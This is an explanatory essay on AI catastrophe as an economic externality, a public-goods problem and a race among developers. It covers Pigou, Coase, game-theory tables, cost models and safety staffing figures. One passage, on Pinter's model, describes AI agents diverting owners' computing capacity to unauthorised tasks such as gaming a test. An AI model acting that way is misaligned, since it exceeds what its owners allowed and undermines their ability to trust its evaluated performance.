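# AI Risk as an Externality, a Public-Goods Problem and a Race to the Bottom

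## The economic ideas behind the argument

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Writers on the subject often use economics to explain why the danger persists. They argue, roughly, that whoever builds a very powerful AI system collects most of the profit and power that come with it, whereas a disaster would fall on everyone, so the builder has too little reason to take care. Research on making such systems safe protects everybody, including people who paid nothing towards it, so too few people pay. Competition makes matters worse because, if the first to finish gains the most, each month spent on precautions gives a less careful rival more time to get ahead. LessWrong's *AI arms race*, a reference entry on a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, argues more briefly that if the benefits go to the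 group that builds the system and the risks affect the whole world, the builders have an incentive to trade safety for speed.

Economists developed most of these ideas for other purposes, pollution above all, and they are easier to follow there.

### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who neither choose it nor profit from it. In the standard example, a factory's smoke blackens its neighbours' walls, and the factory doesn't pay to clean them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, give a product-safety example in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers who worry about their brakes can buy another make of car, which gives the manufacturer a reason to fix the brakes. Pedestrians face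 some of the same risk, but they can't put the same pressure on the manufacturer because they aren't its customers.

Externalities can also be positive. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but the beekeeper earns nothing from the apples and so keeps fewer hives than would be best for the two businesses together. Economists call both cases market failure, meaning that people who trade in their own interest end up worse off than they would under some other available arrangement.

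A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A lighthouse is an example, because its beam guides every ship in range and the keeper cannot switch it off only for the captains who refused to contribute. Each captain is therefore tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from the light while others pay for it.

A commons, such as an open pasture, is like a public good in that it is hard to keep people out, but the grass that one cow eats is gone for the next. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grazing, so the herders together ruin the field.

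Participants in an online discussion, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, disagreed about whether the risk of extinction is more like a lighthouse or a shared pasture. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) One argued for the lighthouse, since one person's safety from extinction uses up nobody else's. Another replied that the scarce resource is risky behaviour, because if one party takes more risk, the others can take less before the total becomes unacceptable. Both seem right, since protection is like a lighthouse that somebody has to fund, while the room for taking risks is like a pasture whose use has to be limited. Townspeople and shipowners did pay for many lighthouses through donations, as one participant noted, but even with that money, nobody could tell how much protection was worth buying, because there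 was no market price.

### Taxing the harm, or bargaining over it

The English economist Arthur Pigou put the problem of externalities in its modern form. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he wrote that industrialists are generally interested only in the private net product of their operations, which is what the business itself gains, and not in the social net product, which counts the effects on everyone. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* reproduces a passage in which he described the smoke of large towns as a "heavy uncharged loss on the community". Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017) quotes his remedy, which was for the state to tax activities that do uncounted harm and pay "bounties", or subsidies, for those that do uncounted good. Today, a Pigouvian tax means a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others.

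Coase (1960), Pigou's best-known critic, gave the best-known numerical example in *The Problem of Social Cost*, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons, three destroy six and four destroy ten. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. Suppose that the third steer earns the rancher $2. A rancher who ignores the damage to the farm will keep it, leaving the two neighbours together $1 poorer. A $3 tax on the third steer would lead the rancher to give it up. If the steer earned $5 instead, the rancher would pay the tax and keep it, which is also the right result, because the gain exceeds the damage. A Pigouvian tax therefore prevents only the harm that exceeds the gain from causing it.

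Ronald Coase argued that the neighbours might solve the problem by bargaining, without the tax. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher will accept anything above $2. If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, he will also give up the steer. The herd is the same size either way, and the law determines only who pays whom. Coase also objected to treating one side as the culprit and the other as the victim, because preventing harm to the farmer harms the rancher. He thought the sensible question was which harm is more serious, and that taxing or banning the activity leads to results that are "not necessarily, or even usually, desirable".

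All of this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find the other parties, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours can do that easily, but smoke may affect "a vast number of people". Coase thought the costs of private arrangements might be prohibitive in that case, and described direct government regulation as an alternative.

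A danger to all of humanity is very different from a dispute between two neighbours. The developer of a risky AI system would have to strike a deal with some eight billion people. Each of them would be better off letting the others pay the developer to slow down, so the offers would never add up to what safety is worth to them all. People not yet born, who would lose the most from an extinction, cannot make an offer at all. Askell and colleagues similarly point out that future generations cannot punish a company or stop it. The parties would also have to agree on the size of the damage. A farmer can count the trampled rows, but people still disagree about which existential risks are real. A Pigouvian tax on AI would avoid the negotiation but not this last problem, because a government cannot set a tax equal to the harm without estimating the harm.

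### Two games that are easy to confuse

Externalities explain why a single developer might take too little care. Writers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why several developers might take less care together than any of them would alone. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anyone.

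In the tables below, two developers, A and B, can each be careful or cut corners. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order determines the kind of game. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting (here, cutting corners) whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

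| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Both cutting corners is the only Nash equilibrium, and promises to be careful do not change it, because each side gains by breaking its own.

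The second table swaps the 3s and the 4s. The result is a trust dilemma, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so. Its older name is the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

| Trust dilemma | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

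Here A no longer wants to cut corners when B is careful. Both being careful is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both cutting corners. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much trust is enough. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will cooperate. Let a be A's payoff when both cooperate, b when only A does, c when only B does, and d when neither does. Then A should cooperate if

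p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

If p is the probability A assigns to the other player being careful, then in the trust dilemma A's expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 2p + 1 from cutting corners, so A should be careful whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the expected payoffs are 3p and 3p + 1, so A does better by cutting corners however much it trusts the other player.

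The formula also shows where somebody might intervene. Cooperation becomes more attractive as trust rises, as the payoff from mutual cooperation or from being the only careful party rises, and as the payoff from exploiting a careful rival or from mutual defection falls. Suppose that mutual corner-cutting is worth 0 instead of 1. In the trust dilemma, A should now be careful if there is any chance that B will be, but in the prisoner's dilemma, A still does better by cutting corners as long as B might be careful. This fits a general observation by Askell and colleagues that every change of payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. It therefore matters which table describes AI development, and people who say "race" do not always say which they mean.

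Both tables simplify heavily. Companies can take more or less care, may neglect safety without deciding to, and often cannot tell whether their rivals are keeping their word. Real competitors also interact repeatedly, so they can retaliate against or reward each other. This can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, which is why Askell and colleagues think one-shot tables tend to be too pessimistic.

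### Where "race to the bottom" came from

A race to the bottom is a process in which rivals each lower their safety standards because the others do, or might. The phrase comes from American law, where the rivals were governments. In 1933 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis complained that US states, competing for company registration fees, had loosened their company laws in a race of laxity. The law professor William Cary made the same charge against Delaware in 1974. Environmental lawyers similarly argued that states would weaken pollution rules to attract factories, and that only federal standards could stop them. The claim was never settled. Richard Revesz, another law professor, attacked the environmental version in 1992, arguing that competition between states need not push standards below the level their residents would want.

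In writing on AI, a "race to the bottom" is usually a race between developers, but the term is also still used in its older sense of a race between regulators. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate easily, so strict rules in one country might set off competition between regulators. They also cite research suggesting that such competition can raise standards.

### How the vocabulary entered writing on AI safety

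The public-goods claim came first and concerned existential risks in general, not just AI. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might come to an end, including nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence. He wrote that reductions in existential risks "are global public goods" and that the market may therefore undersupply them. The paper also discusses an arms race, but over molecular nanotechnology rather than AI.

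Competition entered the discussion of AI through arms control. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) took up a dispute about whether regulation could slow the development of machines at least as capable as skilled humans. Sceptics held that it would fail because jurisdictions would compete with one another, as in the race to the bottom that lawyers had described in other settings. The externality argument appeared in full two years later, when Shulman and Armstrong (2011) published an extended abstract on the blog of the essay volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. In a section headed "Accidental risks and negative externalities", they argued that an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of being first would be concentrated, which creates a collective action problem to the extent that speed and safety conflict. They gave the example of computing power,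 which speeds up progress but also produces systems too fast or too numerous for people to supervise in detail. They had in mind states racing for military advantage, and expected the lead to go to whichever powers were most optimistic or most cavalier about the danger. The abstract promised a mathematical model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) supplied in *Racing to the precipice*.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much larger audience. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 28*, a post written for an online reading group, Bostrom warned of a "race dynamic" in which several projects close to building advanced AI may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning, because the first to succeed will reap large benefits. The post questions one detail of Bostrom's description, which makes precautions sound purely disadvantageous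 to the project taking them. If they were, no project would take any, even without rivals. The winner also has to live in the world that results, so competition should usually reduce safety below the level people want without eliminating it. The post refers readers to Armstrong and colleagues for a fuller treatment of such a model. Miles Brundage, who reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), told the reading group that the race model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and doubted that safety and capability were separate in practice.

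Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, asked what kind of public good safe AI would be, using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods by what their supply depends on. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, and one capable country has enough reason to make it alone. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The non-use of nuclear weapons requires mutual restraint. Assuming that governments lead AI development, Grace argues that the technical problem of making AI safe resembles deflecting an asteroid, and that somebody would probably make a serious attempt at it if there were no race. Grace likens getting countries not to race or seize the benefits for themselves to nuclear restraint, and considers it much harder to achieve.

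By 2019 the focus had shifted from states to companies. Askell, Brundage and a third OpenAI researcher argued that responsible development could be a collective action problem between firms. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, admitted that this might not hold, and left open whether AI development would produce such a problem. They also asked why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept.

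## The case that AI catastrophe is a cost developers impose on others

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accuses governments of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the same complaint in his lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writing that AI labs "do not internalize the risks to all of us" (Jones, 2026). To internalise a cost is to bear it oneself and so take it into account.

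A developer that moves fast keeps the extra profit, but in a disaster it can lose only what it owns, since a court cannot collect money that a company does not have. The remaining losses fall on outsiders and on people not yet born. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore skip some precautions whose total benefits to everyone exceed their cost. It could do so even if it knew the exact risk and wasn't reckless.

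For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, but put most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues infer from this mismatch that incentives are misaligned, though they add that the public also depends on engineers and regulators in many other fields. An engineer whose bridge collapses can expect to pay for the damage, but the externality argument includes the further claim that nobody could make an AI developer pay for the worst harm its system might cause.

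### What a firm would spend, and what everyone would want it to spend

An example shows the size of the gap. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a firm is building a system that will cause a catastrophe with probability

p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x)

where x is the firm's spending on safety in billions of dollars. With no spending the risk is 10%, and each further billion divides the remaining risk by about 2.7. A catastrophe would cost the firm $500 billion, which is all it has. The firm wants to keep the sum of its safety spending and its own expected loss as low as possible:

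x + 500 · 0.1·e^(−x)

It keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by a dollar. That happens when 50·e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln 50, or about $3.9 billion. The remaining risk is 0.2%.

Now suppose the catastrophe would cost everyone, including the firm, a total of $50 trillion. Replacing 500 with 50,000 gives x = ln 5000, or about $8.5 billion, and a remaining risk of 0.002%.

The firm in this example spends billions on safety and removes 98% of the risk, so it is hardly negligent. But the remaining 0.2% chance of catastrophe carries an expected loss of $100 billion, of which the firm bears $1 billion. Spending another $4.6 billion on safety would reduce total expected losses by $99 billion, but it would reduce the firm's own by only just under $1 billion, so the firm doesn't spend it.

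The remaining risk is 100 times too high because the firm counts only a hundredth of the loss. This conflict of interest leaves a larger shortfall in safety spending when safety is more expensive. If each 2.7-fold cut in risk cost $50 billion instead of $1 billion, the firm would spend nothing and leave the risk at 10%, while everyone together would want it to spend about $230 billion and bring the risk down to 0.1%.

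A loss of $50 trillion is also far short of extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so $50 trillion corresponds to about five million deaths. But the example also ignores the firm's staff and owners, who presumably don't want to die.

### Harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped guide, is the most official statement of the argument. It lists market failures among four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers keep to themselves, and slow or uncoordinated institutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many of the potential harms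 affect third parties. In their example, people use an AI system to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. The report says cautiously that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch, and it recommends no policy.

The three adjectives describe different ways a developer can avoid paying for harm. When a harm is spread over millions of people, none of them may find it worth suing over. When it is delayed, the company may have paid out its profits long before it appears. When it is hard to trace, the victim cannot show who caused it. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is divided among those who develop a model, build applications on it, deploy those applications and use them.

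Many present-day harms fit this description. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists environmental damage, loss of privacy, and systematic errors in hiring, lending and healthcare. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models data breaches formally. If a firm's expected loss from a breach is p·L, and outsiders' expected loss is e times as large, the total is (1 + e)·p·L. The firm's own expected loss can lead it to use less AI than it would if there were no breaches, but it never uses less than would be best for everyone, and it may use more. The same reasoning applies to the firm with $500 billion to lose, where e is 99.

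A sudden catastrophe, by contrast, would not be diffuse, and if anybody survived to investigate, it might be quite easy to trace. The passage in the International AI Safety Report therefore explains everyday harms better than it explains extinction. The difficulty with extinction is that the loss would exceed what any company owns and nobody would be left to collect compensation.

### How much safety would selfish people buy?

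In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) left future people out of the calculation to test whether the argument works only for people who care a great deal about the distant future.

He imagines a typical American who faces a one-time risk of extinction from AI about ten years from now. This person can consume all of his or her income or spend part of it on reducing the risk. Spending on safety is worthwhile until the last dollar does as much good through a better chance of survival as it would through consumption. This leads to the condition

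s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here, s is the share of income that goes to safety and δ is the risk of extinction. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The official $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so V is 180. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, and s is slightly less.

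In the full model, risk falls exponentially with spending, as it did for the imaginary firm, but some of it cannot be removed at any price. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of it removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, cutting the total to 0.75%. Even with this pessimistic view of what money can do, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk only to 0.67%. So much spending is justified because, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

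Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He varied the risk from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. His main conclusion from these results is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios without counting future generations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

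In the runs where the best amount to spend is zero, the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Jones has no data on effectiveness, so he tries a wide range of values and gives each the same weight. A reader who thinks that most safety research achieves very little can therefore accept the model and still reject the conclusion.

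If the conclusion does hold, even entirely selfish citizens would want far more safety than they are getting, for the sake of their own lives. The gap between what suits developers and what suits everyone therefore does not depend only on concern for future generations, and a government could act on it without first deciding what it owes them. Counting future people does strengthen the case, since baseline spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP when Jones includes as many of them as there are people alive now.

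However, the model has only one decision-maker, so it contains no developer and no externality. It estimates what safety is worth but doesn't explain why anyone would provide less. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this point in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asking whether private decisions are inefficient and what the externalities are. He also questioned whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Jones asserts in his conclusion that the labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning that some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off. This claim doesn't follow from the model, but it is plausible, because if each American would pay $100,000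 to avoid a 1% risk, a developer that removed the risk would have no way to collect the money.

### Leigh's version

Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, put the argument into a more general form in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In his account, the probability of extinction depends on a stock of dangerous capability, which grows as companies build more powerful and more autonomous models, and a stock of defensive capacity, which includes testing, monitoring and alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). A company can sell capability, but much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and later generations, who pay the company nothing. Firms and states therefore capture much of the upside and "bear only a fraction of the downside", and their inventions are skewed towards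 dangerous capability.

Leigh gives four further reasons why societies do too little to prevent disasters. Future people have no say, countries can leave one another to pay for protection, the true risk may be higher than the estimates, and politicians get little credit for disasters that never happen. Underestimating the risk is a different kind of problem from an external cost, because a developer that had to bear the entire cost of a catastrophe would still take too little care if it thought the catastrophe less likely than it was.

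### Rival firms, the living public and future people

"Everyone else" covers three groups whose positions differ a good deal.

Rival firms come closest to Coase's rancher and farmer, because they are few, have lawyers, and can often tell when another company has damaged their business. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks the owners did not authorise, such as gaming a test. The more the agents divert across the economy, the likelier a loss that hits every firm. Each investor allows for this loss but treats its probability as fixed, since one firm's capacity hardly changes it. When the model has a single industry, investors build too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people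 better off.

Pinter then adds a second industry, and in his example investors build too little AI capacity in the first industry rather than too much, although the external cost is still there. More capacity in the first industry makes the second's product relatively scarce and raises its price. This gives the AI agents in the second industry more reason to do useful work, and total diversion falls. An external cost therefore doesn't by itself show that there is too much of an activity. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for the one-industry economy, and on their central estimates the common risk adds little to diversion for now.

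*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the usual externality, whose harm falls entirely on a third party, with a race to build advanced AI, in which the danger falls on all the racers alike. Each racer would therefore be both a culprit and a victim in a catastrophe.

How well the idea of an externality fits the living public depends on the harm. Sexual images made without consent and leaked medical records are clear externalities, since the victims are identifiable people outside the transaction and a court could put a figure on their loss. A catastrophe that kills most of the public would leave few people to compensate. The public also stands to gain from AI, unlike the neighbours of a smoky factory. Jones describes a thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Under one standard assumption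 about how much people value extra income, they would accept a risk of up to 33%. If the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, they would accept 2% at most, though up to 25% if AI also halved death rates. Some people might therefore have chosen the risk that developers impose on them, but nobody has asked them, and those who would refuse it have no way to opt out.

Future people cannot bargain with a developer, and Leigh observes that they also cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. Whether they fit the textbook case of an externality depends on whether they will exist. A disaster that left the survivors permanently poorer or less free would impose a cost on their descendants, much as buried nuclear waste does. After extinction there would be no descendants to bear a cost. Leigh takes up the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between total and person-affecting views. On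 the total view, the absence of all the good lives that would have followed counts as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is harmed by never being born. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can think extinction terrible for the living and still deny that it imposes a cost on the unborn.

Those who count future lives must also decide how much weight to give them. Economists commonly discount future income by 3% to 5% a year. Leigh points out that applying a 5% rate to lives makes one person today count for more than eight billion people 500 years from now. The living account for most of the social loss from extinction at such a rate, but almost none of it at a rate near zero.

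## The case that AI safety research is an underfunded public good

When a researcher publishes a better way to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, every developer can use it, and people who have never heard of it become a little safer. Almost none of the people who benefit pay the researcher, just as the orchard owner pays the beekeeper nothing. Many writers conclude from this that the world gets too little safety research. Economists have had a precise definition of "too little" since the 1950s.

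### How much of a public good is enough

People buy an ordinary good, such as bread, until one more loaf is worth no more to them than its price. Two people cannot eat the same loaf, so nobody has to add up what it is worth to both. The American economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a public good needs a different rule, because everybody uses the same unit at once. Society should keep providing the good until the benefits that one more unit brings to each person, added together, equal the cost of that unit:

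MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person (what one more unit is worth to them), n is the number of people, and MC is the marginal cost (what one more unit costs to provide).

Suppose five developers can each fund safety research projects that cost $10 million apiece, and all five can use the results no matter who pays. Later projects are worth less because the most useful work is done first. The numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars.

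| Project | Worth to each developer | Worth to all five | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 45 | 10 |
| Third | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Fourth | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Fifth | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The five developers should fund four projects between them, for a total gain of $110 million after costs. A developer acting alone stops after one, because the second project would cost it $10 million and bring it only $9 million. The other four, who already have the results of the first project, don't fund the second either, so the total gain is $50 million. Even the first project may be slow to start, because a developer that pays for it gains $2 million, while one that waits for somebody else to pay gains $12 million.

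The shortfall grows with the number of people who benefit. With fifty developers, the fifth project would be worth $50 million to them in total, so they should fund it too, but a developer acting alone would still stop after one. The example also leaves out the public, whose safety should count toward the total benefit.

Nobody can look up the benefits in Samuelson's formula. Samuelson saw that asking people doesn't work well, because anyone whose share of the bill depends on their answer has a reason to understate how much they benefit.

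### Which safety work fits the definition

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), led from Oxford with co-authors in China, France and elsewhere, sorts goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can shut people out. Economists call an academic journal a club good, because any number of people can read the same article but the publisher can turn away those who don't subscribe.

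Published alignment methods and free evaluation tools come closest to being public goods. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Other developers adopted the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The computing power, funding and skilled staff behind such work are less like public goods because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, they are limited and easy to withhold.

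Much of what companies call safety is closer to a private good, which the seller can charge for. A bank that buys a customer-service chatbot doesn't want it to invent account balances or reveal them to strangers, and will pay more for a reliable one. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that market forces strengthen a firm's incentive to take care when accidents involve its own product, but discipline it too little when a catastrophe would hit outsiders. Filters that stop people from getting help with a biological weapon mostly protect people who are not customers, and a biologist whose harmless question they block may switch to a rival.

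Safety findings that a company keeps to itself are club goods at best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

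That reason is hard to dismiss, because some safety work does speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can largely separate work on monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms from capabilities. They consider technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems much harder to separate. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer describes capabilities work in the language of safety.

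Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, had the same difficulty writing a definition that could support a limit on capabilities research. They think the boundary between safety and capabilities work is too fuzzy for anyone to classify every activity correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let companies relabel capabilities work as safety.

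The underfunding argument is weakest for safety research that also makes AI systems more capable. A firm has its own reason to fund research that improves its product, and the public benefits less if that research also brings dangerous systems closer. The argument is strongest for research that protects people outside the firm, that anyone can copy, and that does little to improve the product.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

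Samuelson's rule gives the right amount of a public good but not who should supply it. That depends on how individual contributions combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island whose residents each maintain a stretch of dike. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as its laziest resident makes it. Other goods depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, or only on the largest. Suppose that three developers put in 2, 5 and 8 units of effort:

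| What protection depends on | Level of protection | Who should add the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 | Whoever can do so most cheaply |
| Best single effort | 8 | The developer at 8 |
| Weakest link | 2 | The developer at 2 |

A breakthrough in alignment research depends on the best single effort, because only one team needs to find it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of advances in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. They suggest concentrating resources on a few such problems and then making sure everyone gets the solutions. One party with enough at stake might pay for all the work, and they think a great power could be that party. Grace similarly thinks somebody would probably make a serious attempt at the technical problem if there were no race.

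Most safety research is more incremental, though. Test suites, repeated experiments and catalogues of failures build up from the work of many contributors, so they depend on total effort. Each developer faces the same choice as in the five-developer example, and the standard solution is to share the cost, often through public subsidies.

Model security is mostly a weakest-link problem. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If three companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief will target the one with the weakest security, so better security at the other two does little to protect the public. The remedy is to hold everyone with a dangerous model, but no one else, to a minimum security standard and to help those who fall short.

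Standards for releasing models work in much the same way, since a user refused by one chatbot can try another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade AI companies on safety, gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. No single government could bring all three up to a common standard. However, a badly graded company with a weaker model may pose less risk than a well-graded one at the frontier, because the grades do not measure danger.

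The dike analogy also exaggerates slightly, because more care by the safest developers still reduces the total risk, though by far less than more care by the riskiest one. Suppose that any of three developers could cause a global catastrophe, with independent chances of 1%, 1% and 10%. The total risk is about 11.8%. If the two careful developers eliminate their own risk, the total falls only to 10%, but if the careless one matches the other two, it falls to about 3%.

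Alignment research has a weakest link too, because a discovered method only works if developers use it. If the method makes models slower or more expensive, the least careful developer may leave it out, and more research funding will not change that.

### Doubts about the label

Calling AI safety a global public good became popular in 2024. Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents that took up the idea and find that the good in question differed among them. In a statement by Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice, it was technical safety measures. In the Manhattan Declaration it was scientific knowledge, and in a Chinese report it was the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included knowledge, institutions and infrastructure.

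The paper supports the basic argument but raises concerns about calling AI safety a public good, most importantly that the label may weaken accountability. People now often treat AI safety as the responsibility of leading developers and powerful states, and the label could make it everyone's responsibility. The same facts can be used to argue that the developer should pay to prevent the danger, as with factory smoke, or that everyone who benefits from safety should contribute, as with a lighthouse. A taxpayer might reasonably ask why the public should fund protection from a risk that a few companies chose to create.

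Blomquist and colleagues also worry that uniform safety rules could be unfair, because only a few nations develop advanced AI and the rules could hold back poorer countries that did little to create the problem. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

Their remaining doubt is that companies have less reason to pay for safety advances if they have to give them away. This is the usual dilemma with knowledge, where secrecy preserves the incentive to discover something but keeps others from using it. It is a reason to find other ways to pay researchers, and it doesn't weaken the case for sharing their results.

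### How much safety work there is

No company publishes a complete safety budget, so the available figures measure different things. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside spending on capabilities. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, the estimate was about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The commentary objects that the count doesn't define "safety", although alignment research, content moderation and policy are different jobs. The employee total also includes sales and administrative staff, who don't work on capabilities either.

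Safety's share is somewhat higher when measured by computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that developers report how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. This figure covers one week at one company, which classified its own work. Anthropic also cautioned, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share does not directly measure effort.

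The field, inside and outside the companies, is small but growing quickly. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. This estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and probably misses some people. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a language model that classified papers by title and abstract. The main philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and plan to give over $1.7 billion in 2026, though these totals are partly guesswork and count some grants twice. Spending 1% of American GDP would provide $310 billion a year, and even the larger sum is only about half a percent of that.

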